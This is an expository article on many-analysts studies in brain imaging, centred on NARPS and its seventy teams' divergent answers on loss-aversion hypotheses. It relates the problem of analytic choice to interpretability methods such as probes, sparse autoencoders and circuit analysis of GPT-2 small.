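# Many-analysts studies of brain imaging and analytic choice in AI interpretability

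## How one dataset can support different conclusions

In a many-analysts study, independent research teams test the same hypotheses on the same data, each in its own way, and the organisers compare the answers. The best-known example from brain imaging is NARPS, the Neuroimaging Analysis Replication and Prediction Study, published in *Nature* as *Variability in the analysis of a single neuroimaging dataset by many teams* (2020). Seventy teams analysed one set of brain scans, no two in the same way, and disagreed about most of the nine hypotheses. Because they all had the same scans, the differences in their answers came from the analyses.

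Mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a neural network's behaviour by its internal components and computations, faces a version of the same problem. A network is in some ways easier to study than a brain, since a researcher can rerun it on exactly the same input and read every number inside it. But she still has to choose which numbers to look at, which inputs to use and how large an effect must be before it counts. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) note that many interpretability methods involve substantial tuning choices, that results vary with seemingly irrelevant factors, and that researchers often underreport how well their results reproduce.

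### Researcher degrees of freedom

Researcher degrees of freedom are the defensible choices an analyst can make in getting from raw data to a reported conclusion. *False-Positive Psychology* (Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn, 2011) introduced the term with an example from reaction-time experiments, where researchers usually discard responses that are too slow to be genuine. In about 30 articles from one journal, the cut-off for "too slow" ranged from the slowest 2.5% of responses to anything over 5,000 milliseconds. None of these rules is wrong, so a researcher who tries several can always justify the one she chooses.

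To show where this leads, they ran a real experiment and reported that listening to "When I'm Sixty-Four" by the Beatles had made students almost a year and a half younger, according to their dates of birth (p = .040). The report was truthful but incomplete. They left out a third song, which 14 more participants had heard or been tested alongside, and many other measurements. They also left out that they had checked the results after about every ten participants without deciding in advance when to stop. The effect depended on adjusting for the age of each student's father, and without that adjustment the p-value was .33.

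Such freedom quickly raises the chance of a false positive. A conventional significance test has a false-positive rate of 5%, so when no effect exists, one dataset in twenty still yields a positive result by chance. If an analyst runs ten independent tests, she avoids a false positive in all of them with probability 0.95^10, or about 60%, which leaves about a 40% chance of at least one.

Ten analyses of one dataset are not independent, though. They reuse the same people and mostly the same measurements, so a chance pattern that makes one analysis significant tends to make the others significant too. False positives are therefore concentrated in fewer datasets, and the chance that a given dataset yields at least one is below the 40% expected from independent analyses. If the ten analyses were identical, it would be 5%.

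Simmons and colleagues measured where real practice falls between these limits. They generated 15,000 samples of random numbers containing no effect, starting with two conditions of 20 observations each, and let a simulated analyst use four common freedoms.

| Freedom the analyst uses | Samples with at least one false positive |
|---|---|
| Test two outcome measures (correlated at 0.5) and their average | 9.5% |
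| Add 10 observations per condition if the first test fails | 7.7% |
| Control for gender, or for its interaction with the treatment, or neither | 11.7% |
| Run three conditions and drop any one of them, or none | 12.6% |
| The two outcome measures and the extra observations together | 14.4% |
| The same, plus the gender control | 30.9% |
| All four | 60.7% |

The first row shows the effect of shared data. Three independent tests would produce at least one false positive 14.3% of the time, but the rate here is 9.5% because the two measures overlap with their average. The last row shows that the rate can still be high despite such overlap. Three outcomes, two sample sizes, three ways of handling gender and four comparisons between conditions give roughly 72 ways to analyse one experiment. If those were independent tests, at least one would produce a false positive more than 97% of the time.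 Because they share data, the figure is 60.7%, so a false positive is still more likely than not.

Ten teams that find the same effect in one dataset provide weaker evidence for it than ten teams that find it in separate datasets, because a chance pattern in the shared data can affect all ten results.

### Forking paths

The simulated analyst tries every analysis and reports what worked, but many researchers truthfully say they ran only one. *The garden of forking paths* (Gelman and Loken, 2013) showed that running one analysis does not protect against false positives if the data influenced which analysis it was. Let y be the data, φ the full set of analysis choices and T the resulting test. A researcher who fixes φ in advance computes T(y; φ), and her 5% error rate holds. One who fishes for a significant result computes T for many values of φ and reports the best. Gelman and Loken were concerned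 with a researcher who computes a single test, T(y; φ(y)), where φ(y) means that different data would have led her to a different test.

Their example is a study of whether Democrats and Republicans do better on a mathematics test when its questions concern health care or the military. The hypothesis is that context matters. It can explain a pattern that appears only among men, who may be more ideological, or only among women, who may be more sensitive to context. The researcher looks at the data, sees that the men stand out and tests the men. If the women had stood out, she would have tested them instead. If neither group has a real effect, she gets a false positive whenever either group would have produced one. Her error rate is therefore 1 − 0.95^2, or 9.75%, even though she ran only one test and did not think of it as a search.

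A p-value depends on data that might have occurred, so anyone who relies on one should also accept considering the analyses researchers would have run on such data. Gelman and Loken admit that this reasoning is somewhat paradoxical. They also say that having many possible analyses does little harm when effects are large, samples big and measurements precise, and that the trouble concentrates in small, noisy studies. In a later blog post, *Forking paths come from choices in data processing* (2018), Gelman added that decisions about cleaning and preparing data create forking paths just as much as the choice of test does.

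Fixing the analysis in advance, which researchers call preregistration, restores the 5% error rate, but two researchers can still choose different analyses. The NARPS organisers say that in their own field preregistration would reduce researcher degrees of freedom without preventing variability between teams. The teams had received their nine hypotheses in advance, but the steps between the scans and the answer left room for disagreement.

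### Five steps from a scan to an answer

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks changes in blood oxygen, an indirect sign of neural activity, while a person does a task in a scanner. The image consists of small volumes called voxels, and the raw data are a series of measurements over time for each one. A typical analysis takes five steps to get from these data to a statement such as "this region responds to potential gains". The figures below, from NARPS, show how much methods varied among the roughly 65 teams whose brain maps the organisers could compare.

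1. Preprocessing. The analyst corrects for head movement and aligns each person's brain to a common template. The choice is which software and settings to use. In NARPS 48% of the teams took data that a standard program, fMRIPrep, had prepared, and the others built their own procedure.

2. Smoothing. The analyst blurs the image, averaging each voxel with its neighbours to suppress noise. The choice is the width of the blur, which ran from 0 to 9 millimetres with a median of 5. A wide blur favours broad patches of activity and can wash out small ones.

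3. Statistical model. For every voxel, a regression estimates how closely the signal follows the events of the task. The result is a statistical map, an image that gives a test statistic for each voxel. The choice is which events and which nuisance variables go into the regression (73% of teams included head movement), and in which software package. SPM and FSL were the most common.

4. Correction for many voxels. This is the problem of the ten tests on a far larger scale. With 100,000 voxels and a 5% test, about 5,000 would pass by chance in a brain where nothing was happening. The analyst therefore sets a stricter cut-off and removes everything below it, which leaves a thresholded map. The choice is the method of correction. Most teams used parametric methods, which assume a mathematical form for the noise. Fourteen used nonparametric ones, which typically estimate the noise by reshuffling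 the data.

5. Reading off a region. The hypothesis names a part of the brain, and the analyst checks whether any activity there has survived. The choice is where the region's borders lie, and how much surviving activity inside them amounts to a yes.

A pipeline is one complete sequence of such steps, from raw data to result. With only three reasonable options at each of five steps, there would be 243 (3^5) pipelines for the same scans.

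### Three instruments for looking inside a network

Interpretability researchers study something very unlike a brain, and their methods are easier to understand with an example. The most useful one is a small language task called indirect object identification (IOI). In the sentence "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for ___", the natural next word is "Mary", the indirect object. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, chose this task to study GPT-2 small, an early language model with 12 layers, because a simple procedure solves it: find the names, discard the one that occurs twice and output the one that remains. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit for this kind of work, describes IOI as the most-replicated task in its literature.

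Even whether GPT-2 small can do the task depends on how the researcher scores it. Wang and colleagues counted how often the model gave "Mary" a higher probability than "John" and got 99.3%. Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, let the model write its own continuation, required the first word to be the right name, and got 79.7% on a similar set of 300 prompts.

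As GPT-2 small processes the sentence, it keeps a list of 768 numbers for each word. This list is called the residual stream, and every layer reads it and adds to it. The numbers are activations, and all three instruments work on some kind of activation.

A probe is a simple classifier trained to read a property from a model's internal activations. For the example sentence, a researcher might take the activations at the word "for" and train a probe to tell whether the answer is the person named first or second. Moghadasi and Ghaderi trained a probe on the residual stream entering layer 8 to predict whether the model would get a prompt wrong. Given a random failed prompt and a random successful one, the probe ranked the failed one as riskier about 93% of the time. Barez and colleagues stress that a successful probe shows that the information is present in the activations, but the network may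 never use it.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network trained to rewrite a model's activations as a few active "features" from a large dictionary. Researchers use SAEs because single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, while many SAE features respond to something a person can name. Standard training minimises the error in reconstructing the activations plus a penalty on the features' total activity. The researcher chooses the weight of that penalty and the number of features in the dictionary. The SAE that Moghadasi and Ghaderi took from an earlier release uses 24,576 features to represent activations of 768 numbers.

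They looked for features that were more active when GPT-2 small failed at IOI. The strongest was feature 17,491, which had an automatic label about cryptographic keys. It was active almost exclusively on prompts in which the object changing hands was "the keys". The model failed on 42 of those 45 prompts, against 19 of the 255 prompts with the other seven objects. To test whether a cryptography feature was causing the failures, they ablated feature 17,491 by setting its activation to zero. Accuracy on the keys prompts fell from 6.7% to 4.4%. They then generated prompts from five different random seeds. The model failed on most keys prompts in all five sets, but feature 17,491 was the strongest in only one.

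A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections said to carry out one behaviour. The components in the IOI circuit are attention heads, which move information from one word's position to another's. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, and Wang and colleagues included 26 in the circuit. Some detect that "John" has occurred before. S-inhibition heads steer later heads away from the repeated name. Name mover heads then copy the other name, "Mary", to the output.

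Ablation, which supplies the evidence for a circuit, also requires choosing a replacement value. Wang and colleagues found that replacing a head's output with zeros gave noisy results, since later parts of the network may rely on its usual level. They instead used each head's average activation over sentences with the same structure but three unrelated names, such as "When Anna and Peter went to the store, Susan bought flowers for". This removes the information about who is who but keeps the grammar. To test the circuit as a whole, they ablated every component under study that was outside it and measured how well the rest of the network still did the task. They also found backup heads, which copy the name only after the usual name movers are ablated, so ablating one component can change what others do.

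A circuit's faithfulness is how closely it reproduces, on its own, the full model's behaviour on a task. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) gives figures for a version of the IOI circuit, using the gap between the model's raw scores (logits) for the right name and the wrong one. The gap was 4.11 for the full model and 3.24 for the circuit, so the circuit retains 79% of it. Converted to odds in favour of the right name, the same gaps are about 61 to 1 and 26 to 1, so the circuit retains less than half of the full model's odds.

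### Comparing the answers

The Jaccard index measures how much two sets overlap, such as the heads in a circuit or the active voxels in a brain that two analysts report. It is the number of members the sets share divided by the number that appear in either. If one analyst reports heads A, B, C and D and another reports C, D, E and F, they share two of the six heads reported, so the index is 2/6, or about 0.33, even though half of each list appears in the other. Identical sets score 1, and sets with nothing in common score 0.

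The Jaccard index is useful because it ignores whatever both analysts left out. If two brain maps of 10,000 voxels each mark 100 as active and share 20, they agree on 98.4% of voxels, nearly all of them inactive in both. Their Jaccard index is only 0.11, because they share 20 of the 180 voxels that at least one map marks as active. However, a difference in size alone can look like disagreement, since a circuit of 10 components that lies entirely within a circuit of 100 scores only 0.1. Some overlap also occurs by chance, and two random selections of 26 of GPT-2 small's 144 heads would score about 0.1 on average. Researchers in interpretability often compare circuits by their connections instead of their heads. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025), for example, counts 32,491 possible connections in GPT-2 small, so small random circuits would barely overlap.

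One of the two ways to collect answers for comparison is a many-analysts study, which recruits people to analyse the same data. The NARPS organisers gave minimal instructions and asked each team to work as it would in its own laboratory, because they wanted to see the variation that goes into the published literature. This design captures choices that no organiser would have thought to list, and mistakes as well. However, the variation is hard to explain, because teams differ in software, smoothing and correction method all at once, and a few dozen teams are too few to separate the effect of one choice from another. The NARPS organisers urged caution about some of their estimates for this reason.

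In a multiverse analysis, a single group lists defensible options for each analytic choice, runs every combination (each called a specification), and reports all the results. By comparing specifications that differ in only one choice, the group can see which choices change the conclusion. But the results cover only the options the group listed, and may include combinations that no analyst has ever used. The share of specifications that support a finding is therefore not the probability that the finding is true, and adding a few near-duplicates of one option would change that share.

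The NARPS organisers recommended analysing every complex dataset with several pipelines, and preferably with more than one team. That takes a lot of resources in fMRI, but a circuit search on a model the size of GPT-2 small needs so little compute that it can be repeated thousands of times. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) already applies the multiverse design to circuits.

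## NARPS: what seventy teams were asked and what they answered

Most people turn down a coin toss that would win them $100 or lose them $80. They usually want the possible gain to be about twice the possible loss, a tendency known as loss aversion. Brain-imaging studies had produced conflicting evidence about its cause, and the NARPS organisers designed their experiment around that conflict.

### The dispute over loss aversion

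One explanation is that the prospect of losing money provokes fear or anxiety. If so, brain regions involved in negative emotion, such as the amygdala, should become more active as the possible loss grows. The alternative is that a single system tracks how much a gamble is worth. Its activity should rise with possible gains and fall more steeply with possible losses. The main candidates are the ventromedial prefrontal cortex (vmPFC), at the lower front of the brain, and the ventral striatum, a small region deep inside it.

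Tom, Fox and colleagues scanned 16 people while they accepted or rejected 50/50 gambles, and reported the results in *The Neural Basis of Loss Aversion in Decision-Making Under Risk* (2007). Activity in the vmPFC, the striatum and several other regions rose with the possible gain, and in many of the same places it fell with the possible loss. No region became more active as the possible loss grew. No voxel in the amygdala passed even a very lenient cut-off when they compared the worst gambles with the best. They concluded that one system handles both gains and losses.

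Other evidence linked loss aversion to the amygdala. *fMRI data of mixed gambles* (Botvinik-Nezer, Iwanir and colleagues, 2019), which describes the NARPS scans, cites a 2010 study by De Martino and colleagues of two people with damage to the amygdala on both sides of the brain. Neither was loss-averse, although healthy people matched to them were. Canessa, Crespi and colleagues then scanned 56 people for *The Functional and Structural Neural Basis of Individual Differences in Loss Aversion* (2013) and found that activity in the amygdala and the posterior insula did track the size of possible losses. Like Tom and colleagues, they also found regions that responded to gains and losses in opposite directions, and they concluded that both kinds of process were involved.

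The conflict may have come from sample size, since 16 people may be too few to reveal a weak response. The gambles also differed. Tom and colleagues offered gains up to $40 and losses up to $20, whereas the other two studies used the same range for both. Canessa and colleagues listed this among several differences in method that could explain the inconsistent results.

### The experiment

The NARPS organisers ran both versions, with different people in each. On each trial, participants saw a 50/50 gamble and had four seconds to accept or reject it, strongly or weakly. Possible losses ranged from 5 to 20 Israeli shekels in both versions. Possible gains ranged from 10 to 40 in the "equal indifference" version, which copied Tom and colleagues, and from 5 to 20 in the "equal range" version. Each person saw all 256 combinations of gain and loss over four scanning runs. Participants received 20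 shekels at the start, and at the end the experimenters picked one gamble at random and played it for real money if the participant had accepted it.

The two versions present quite different choices. In the equal-indifference version, a participant who weighs every loss exactly twice as heavily as a gain of the same size would accept 120 of the 256 gambles, reject 120 and have no preference about the other 16. In the equal-range version she would accept only 30 and reject 220. A loss of 10 shekels is part of many gambles she would accept in the first version but none in the second, so her brain may respond to it differently.

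Of the 119 people who completed the experiment, the organisers excluded nine under preregistered rules. Five made choices that did not depend reliably on both the gain and the loss, and four missed too many trials. Software failures ruled out two more. That left 108 people, 54 in each version.

The shared dataset still contained at least two people whom another analyst might have removed. One seems to have swapped the accept and reject buttons, a mistake that no registered exclusion rule covered. Another moved so much that the organisers left that person out of their own check of the data. The organisers published quality reports with the scans and let users decide whom to exclude.

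### What the teams received and returned

The organisers recruited teams of up to three people through social media and at a 2018 conference on neuroeconomics, the study of how the brain makes economic decisions. Ninety-seven teams registered, 82 signed a promise not to discuss their results until the study ended, and 70 submitted by the deadline. The 70 teams had 180 members, including 62 heads of research groups, and all but one team had published fMRI work. The organisers offered everyone co-authorship, whatever their results.

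Each team had up to 100 days to test nine hypotheses, each about one brain region, one feature of the gamble (gain or loss) and one version of the task. Teams received the raw scans and could also use a version preprocessed with fMRIPrep. For each hypothesis, they answered yes or no to whether their analysis found a significant effect in that region. The instructions were minimal, and each team chose its own criteria for answering.

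The organisers' one technical requirement was that teams correct for the number of voxels in the whole brain, although each hypothesis named a region. They chose this so that teams would not have to create and share outlines of the regions, but it makes a positive answer harder to reach. A response in a small region has to be strong to pass a cut-off set for the whole brain. In the standard atlas the organisers used for a later check, the ventral striatum has 173 voxels, while the brain maps they compared had more than 110,000.

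Along with its nine answers, each team submitted a detailed report of its methods and both an unthresholded and a thresholded statistical map for each hypothesis. Teams also rated, from 1 to 10, how confident they were in each answer and how similar they expected it to be to other teams' answers.

### The answers

| Hypothesis | Version | Teams answering yes |
|---|---|---|
| 1. vmPFC activity rises with possible gains | Equal indifference | 26 (37.1%) |
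| 2. vmPFC activity rises with possible gains | Equal range | 15 (21.4%) |
| 3. Ventral striatum activity rises with possible gains | Equal indifference | 16 (22.9%) |
| 4. Ventral striatum activity rises with possible gains | Equal range | 23 (32.9%) |
| 5. vmPFC activity falls with possible losses | Equal indifference | 59 (84.3%) |
| 6. vmPFC activity falls with possible losses | Equal range | 23 (32.9%) |
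| 7. Amygdala activity rises with possible losses | Equal indifference | 4 (5.7%) |
| 8. Amygdala activity rises with possible losses | Equal range | 4 (5.7%) |
| 9. Amygdala activity rises more with possible losses in the equal-range version | Both | 4 (5.7%) |

Only the hypothesis that vmPFC activity falls as possible losses increase in the equal-indifference version had broad support. Nearly all teams answered no to the three amygdala hypotheses. Between a fifth and two fifths of the teams answered yes to each of the other five.

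These answers bear on the original dispute, but the organisers warn against reading too much into them, because they designed NARPS to compare analyses, not to settle the scientific question. The supplement to *Variability in the analysis of a single neuroimaging dataset by many teams* lists four main claims from the 2007 study. Most teams supported two of them, that vmPFC activity falls with possible losses and that the amygdala does not respond. Most did not find that activity rises with possible gains in either the vmPFC or the ventral striatum. The vmPFC's response to losses was supported by 84% of teams in one version of the task and 33% in the other, so the choice of gambles may well explain part of the earlier conflict. Only four teams found the amygdala response that Canessa and colleagues had reported with equal ranges.

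A "no" is weaker evidence than a "yes" here, because it means only that the effect did not pass a team's cut-off, and a real effect can be too small to pass. When the organisers combined the teams' maps, they found evidence for three of the hypotheses that most teams had answered with a no.

### How the organisers arrived at 20%

The figure people most often quote from NARPS is that 20% of teams differed from the majority. The organisers calculated it by averaging, across the nine hypotheses, the share of teams that gave the less common answer. The minority was the 26 teams that answered yes for hypothesis 1 and the 11 that answered no for hypothesis 5. Across all nine hypotheses, 126 of the 630 answers were in the minority, or exactly 20%.

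At most 50% of the teams can be in the minority. The organisers describe a minority of 20% as roughly midway between complete agreement and random answers. If all seventy teams tossed coins, the minority would average about 45%, because chance would rarely split the teams into two equal halves.

The size of the minority varies widely between hypotheses. The three amygdala hypotheses account for only 12 of the 126 minority answers, while the minority averages 29% on the five hypotheses with mixed support. Two teams drawn at random would disagree on a hypothesis about 30% of the time, averaged over all nine, and 47% of the time on hypothesis 1.

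The teams did not anticipate how much they would disagree. The median confidence rating was between 6 and 8 out of 10 for every hypothesis. Confidence was somewhat higher where teams agreed more (a rank correlation of 0.69 across the hypotheses), so they had some sense of which results were secure. But their ratings of how similar their answers would be to other teams' answers were not significantly related to actual agreement. For hypothesis 1, on which the teams split 26 to 44, the median similarity rating was 7.

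After the project ended, three teams changed their minds on five answers in total, all from yes to no. The organisers kept the original answers in the published results because the prediction markets had used them.

### Which choices went with a positive answer

To find out why teams differed, the organisers coded each team's methods from its report and fitted a logistic regression to the answers of 64 teams. The regression estimates how the odds of a yes change with each feature of the analysis, holding the others fixed. The organisers describe this work as exploratory. The hypothesis being tested was by far the most important factor, adding 0.35 to the model's pseudo-R², a measure of fit. The features of the analysis added much less.

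| Feature of the analysis | Link with a yes answer | Added pseudo-R² | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothness of the team's final map | Smoother maps, more yes answers | 0.04 | < 0.001 |
| Software package | FSL more often than SPM | 0.04 | 0.004 |
| Correction for many voxels | Parametric more often than nonparametric | 0.02 | 0.024 |
| Data already prepared with fMRIPrep | None detected | 0.01 | 0.132 |
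| Head movement in the model | None detected | 0.00 | 0.281 |

Smoothness here means the estimated width over which neighbouring voxels in the finished map have similar values. It averaged 9.7 millimetres and ranged from 2.5 to 21.3. The blur that teams applied explains much of this variation (the correlation is 0.71), but in a separate analysis it had no significant link with the answers. The organisers infer that other steps, such as how a team modelled head movement, produced the smoothness linked to the answers. Smoother maps may lead to more positive answers because their neighbouring voxels carry much the same information, so standard parametric corrections count fewer independent tests and set a more lenient threshold.

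The odds of answering yes were 6.69 times as high for teams using FSL as for teams using SPM, which would raise a 25% chance of a yes to 69%. But teams chose their own software, and FSL users may differ from SPM users in other ways that the model did not include.

The estimates also depend on small groups of teams, such as the 14 that used nonparametric correction. The organisers therefore repeated the analysis with a bootstrap, which repeatedly draws a new set of teams at random from the original ones, allowing repeats, to see whether a result holds. The link with smoothness held and is reasonably secure, but the bootstrap gave inconsistent support for the effects of software and correction method.

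The two findings of no detectable effect are also hard to interpret. The fMRIPrep comparison was between one standard procedure and dozens of different ones, and the study had too few teams to test each preparation step separately. Modelling head movement had no significant link of its own to the teams' answers, but the regression also included smoothness, and teams that modelled head movement tended to have less smooth maps. If modelling head movement affected the answers by changing smoothness, that effect would have been counted under smoothness.

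Some choices varied too much to test. The vmPFC has no agreed anatomical boundary, and teams defined it using different atlases, an online database of earlier findings or their own visual judgement. Their statistical models also differed. The organisers counted 44 teams that ignored participants' response times, and the others included them in several ways. Fontanesi and Tisdall (2020), who belonged to one of the analysis teams, think this matters because response times in this task depend closely on how attractive a gamble is, so it is hard to separate a response to value from a response to the time spent deciding. They suspect that this and the large differences between individuals made effects harder to detect than in other tasks, and they call for similar studies with other tasks and kinds of brain measurement. The organisers agree that a simpler task might have produced less disagreement.

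### The prediction markets

NARPS also tested whether researchers could predict the outcome. About six weeks after the teams had submitted, and before anyone outside the organising group knew the results, the organisers opened two prediction markets for ten days. In one, 83 members of the analysis teams traded, knowing their own team's answers but not the others'. In the other, 65 researchers who had not analysed the data traded.

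Each trader received tokens worth $50 and could buy or sell shares in the nine hypotheses. A share paid out the fraction of teams that had answered yes. For example, a share in hypothesis 5 bought at 0.69 paid 0.84, because 84% of teams had said yes. All prices started at 0.50, and an automated market maker adjusted them after every trade. Traders who thought a price was too low expected to profit by buying, which pushed it up, and those who thought it was too high expected to profit by selling. The final price is therefore the market's estimate of the fraction of teams that said yes.

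| Hypothesis | Actual share of yes answers | Team members' price | Outsiders' price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. vmPFC, gains, equal indifference | 0.37 | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| 2. vmPFC, gains, equal range | 0.21 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| 3. Ventral striatum, gains, equal indifference | 0.23 | 0.74 | 0.88 |
| 4. Ventral striatum, gains, equal range | 0.33 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| 5. vmPFC, losses, equal indifference | 0.84 | 0.95 | 0.69 |
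| 6. vmPFC, losses, equal range | 0.33 | 0.81 | 0.69 |
| 7. Amygdala, losses, equal indifference | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.56 |
| 8. Amygdala, losses, equal range | 0.06 | 0.27 | 0.58 |
| 9. Amygdala, difference between versions | 0.06 | 0.19 | 0.48 |

Both markets greatly overestimated how many teams would answer yes. On average, 28% of teams answered yes to a hypothesis, while team members had predicted 60% and outsiders 69%. Of the 18 final prices, 17 were too high. The other, the outsiders' price for hypothesis 5, was too low, and that was the only hypothesis to which most teams answered yes.

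Team members ranked the hypotheses much better than the outsiders did. The rank correlation between prices and the actual shares was 0.96 for team members and 0.55 for outsiders, though with only nine hypotheses the outsiders' correlation was not statistically significant. Team members tended to trade in line with their own team's answers, which gave them some information about what other teams had found. The outsiders put their highest prices on the ventral striatum's response to gains, which on average less than a third of the teams reported. This is roughly what one would expect from people relying on the literature, since earlier studies had often linked this region to reward.

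The team members' optimism is harder to explain. The organisers checked whether the traders came mostly from teams with positive results, but for every hypothesis except the fifth, the traders' own teams had said yes slightly less often than the teams as a whole. These traders knew what their own analysis had found and still expected most other teams to find more. Those who rated themselves as more expert in neuroimaging or decision science earned no more than the others. Prices in both markets also moved further from the true values over the ten days.

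A mistake by the organisers may have inflated the outsiders' prices for the two simple amygdala hypotheses (7 and 8). For the first four days, the trading page described these hypotheses as predicting a fall in activity instead of a rise, although the detailed description was correct. The organisers fixed the error and told all the traders. The error cannot be the whole explanation for those prices, because the outsiders also priced the third amygdala hypothesis, which the page had described correctly, at 0.48.

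Researchers in neighbouring fields may share this optimism. Fontanesi and Tisdall mention a Twitter poll of 601 researchers who record the brain's electrical and magnetic signals. About 65% thought a similar exercise in their field would produce more consistent results than fMRI had.

### What the organisers recommended

In *Research Teams Reach Different Results From Same Brain-Scan Data* (Williams, 2020), John Ioannidis, a Stanford epidemiologist who took no part in NARPS, called it a landmark study that clearly showed what many scientists had suspected. The organisers maintain that fMRI can give reliable answers, citing the combined maps and the many fMRI findings that other researchers have replicated. Their recommendations in *Variability in the analysis of a single neuroimaging dataset by many teams* mostly aim to make the effect of analytic choices visible.

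The NARPS organizers ask researchers to publish their unthresholded maps alongside the thresholded ones. A thresholded map shows only the voxels that passed, so other researchers cannot tell whether the rest failed narrowly or showed nothing. Full maps also let them combine results from several groups. The organizers also want researchers to share data and code routinely, so that others can rerun an analysis or check it for errors. Only four of the seventy teams published their code.

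The main proposal is to use several pipelines. The supplement suggests keeping the analysts unaware of which hypotheses are of interest, and saving computing time by concentrating on the choices that previous work has found to matter. It also recommends well-tested software over custom code, as long as users understand what the software does. Large-scale use would need tools that run many pipelines automatically. Statisticians have since worked on how to combine the results, and *Statistical inference for same data meta-analysis in neuroimaging multiverse analyzes* tests its methods on the maps of 55 NARPS teams. Its methods assume that every pipeline is correct, but the organisers found errors in the statistical models of several of the seventy teams.

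The organisers could not know which of the nine hypotheses were true, so they could measure how much the teams disagreed but could not tell which were right. Even pipelines that agree can all be wrong. The organisers therefore recommend testing pipelines on simulated data, where the researcher sets the right answer, and checking how well the pipelines' results predict new data. They do not expect such tests to identify a single best pipeline, because different questions call for different analyses.

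## Why the teams' brain maps agreed more than their answers

Each NARPS team based each yes-or-no answer on a statistical map, which had a full and a thresholded version. The organisers compared both versions across teams in *Variability in the analysis of a single neuroimaging dataset by many teams* and found that the full maps agreed far better than the thresholded ones.

### The same maps before and after thresholding

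The organisers could compare thresholded maps from 65 teams. Over the whole brain, two teams' maps typically matched at 93% to 99% of voxels, depending on the hypothesis, mostly because both teams marked the same voxels as inactive. Among voxels that at least one of the two teams marked as active, the median agreement (the Jaccard index) was between 0.00 and 0.06.

Differences in map size explain part of this. For every hypothesis, some teams had no active voxels and others had tens of thousands, and an empty map can't overlap with any other. Even the most frequently active voxel for each hypothesis was active in only 23% to 77% of the maps.

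The organisers compared the unthresholded maps, which came from 64 teams, using a rank correlation. This measures how closely two maps agree on the order of the voxels from lowest to highest, from 1 (identical) through 0 (unrelated) to −1 (reversed). The average correlation over all pairs of teams ranged from 0.18 to 0.52 across the hypotheses. The organisers then sorted the maps into three clusters by similarity. For every hypothesis, one cluster was large, and the average correlation within it was between 0.44 and 0.85. Sorting similar maps together necessarily raises the correlation within a cluster, but the size of the large cluster still shows that many teams found much the same pattern.

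A rank correlation ignores how high the values are. If every value in one team's map is twice the corresponding value in another's, the two maps correlate perfectly. But a region that scores 4 in the first map and 2 in the second passes a cut-off of 3.1 only in the first. The organisers measured the spread in values separately and found that, in many places, the teams' values for the same voxel varied several times more than one would expect across different datasets.

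Similar maps therefore led to different answers. In the main cluster for hypothesis 1, 38% of the teams answered yes and 62% answered no.

The teams disagreed for three reasons. Some made modelling errors, and many made defensible choices that changed the numbers. All of them also had to reduce a continuous map to a yes or a no, so a small difference near the cut-off could produce opposite answers.

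### Seven maps with the opposite sign

For the two hypotheses about gains in the equal-indifference version (1 and 3), seven teams had maps that showed the opposite pattern to the main cluster. These teams tended to find that activity fell as the possible gain increased, whereas most teams found that it rose.

The organisers traced four of the seven to the same kind of error. A correct model needs one term for the brain's response to seeing any gamble and another for how that response changes with the size of the gain, and these four teams' models did not properly separate the two. This matters because activity in regions that respond to value tends to move in the opposite direction to the brain's overall response to a task.

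Here is an invented example of how the sign can flip. Suppose a voxel's signal drops by 10 units whenever a gamble appears, but by 0.1 units less for every shekel of possible gain. The drop is 9 units for a gain of 10 shekels and 6 units for a gain of 40, so the signal rises with the gain. A model without a separate term for the gamble itself has to fit a line through zero. For gains of 10, 20, 30 and 40 shekels, the best such line slopes downwards by about 0.23 units per shekel, so the analyst would conclude that activity falls as gains grow. The NARPS maps fit this explanation, since the average of the seven opposite-sign maps correlated at 0.87 with the map of the overall response to the task.

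Two of the other three teams included several variables correlated with the gain in their models, which changed what the gain term measured. This is harder to call an error, because such a model may be correct for a slightly different question. The organisers did not have the modelling details for the seventh team.

The yes/no answers could not have revealed these errors, because most of the seven teams answered no to hypothesis 1, as did many teams whose maps had the expected sign but fell short of the cut-off. The organisers found the errors because they had asked for the full maps. These errors explain little of the overall disagreement, however. The main cluster contains none of the seven teams, and 38% of its teams answered yes, almost the same as the 37% of all teams.

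### Defensible choices

Earlier work had shown that reasonable analysis choices can change results. Bowring, Maumet and Nichols (2019), in *Exploring the impact of analysis software on task fMRI results*, reanalysed the data from three published studies with each of the three main software packages, AFNI, FSL and SPM. The maps looked similar, but the values and the locations of significant activity differed substantially. In one study, on a balloon-pumping game, all three packages recovered most of the published regions, but only FSL found a response in visual areas.

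A more controlled comparison comes from 24 pipelines that one laboratory ran on scans of 1,080 people moving their right hands. The pipelines differed only in software (SPM or FSL), smoothing width, number of head-movement variables and one detail of how they modelled the blood response. *Statistical inference for same data meta-analysis in neuroimaging multiverse analyzes* sorts the resulting maps by similarity. All the maps were highly correlated, and they formed two groups, one for each software package.

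Either package is a reasonable choice. The NARPS organisers could not isolate the effect of every such choice, but they could remove two of them and see what differences remained.

### One rule for every map

The organisers suspected that much of the disagreement came from how teams corrected for the number of voxels and where they drew each region's borders. To test this, they applied the same threshold and the same regions to the unthresholded maps from 64 teams. They used a standard atlas for the amygdala and the ventral striatum, and for the vmPFC they combined atlas regions with a map built from earlier studies. They counted a team as finding activity if at least one voxel in the region passed p < 0.001 as part of a cluster of more than ten voxels, a rule known to be lenient.

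| Hypothesis | Teams' own answers: yes | One rule for all maps: yes |
|---|---|---|
| 1. vmPFC, gains, equal indifference | 37% | 73% |
| 2. vmPFC, gains, equal range | 21% | 39% |
| 3. Ventral striatum, gains, equal indifference | 23% | 16% |
| 4. Ventral striatum, gains, equal range | 33% | 23% |
| 5. vmPFC, losses, equal indifference | 84% | 91% |
| 6. vmPFC, losses, equal range | 33% | 56% |
| 7. Amygdala, losses, equal indifference | 6% | 6% |
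| 8. Amygdala, losses, equal range | 6% | 2% |
| 9. Amygdala, difference between versions | 6% | 5% |

The common rule changed the answers, and on hypotheses 1 and 6 the majority switched from no to yes. But the teams disagreed about as much as before. Across the nine hypotheses, an average of 19% of teams were in the minority under the common rule, compared with 20% for the teams' own answers.

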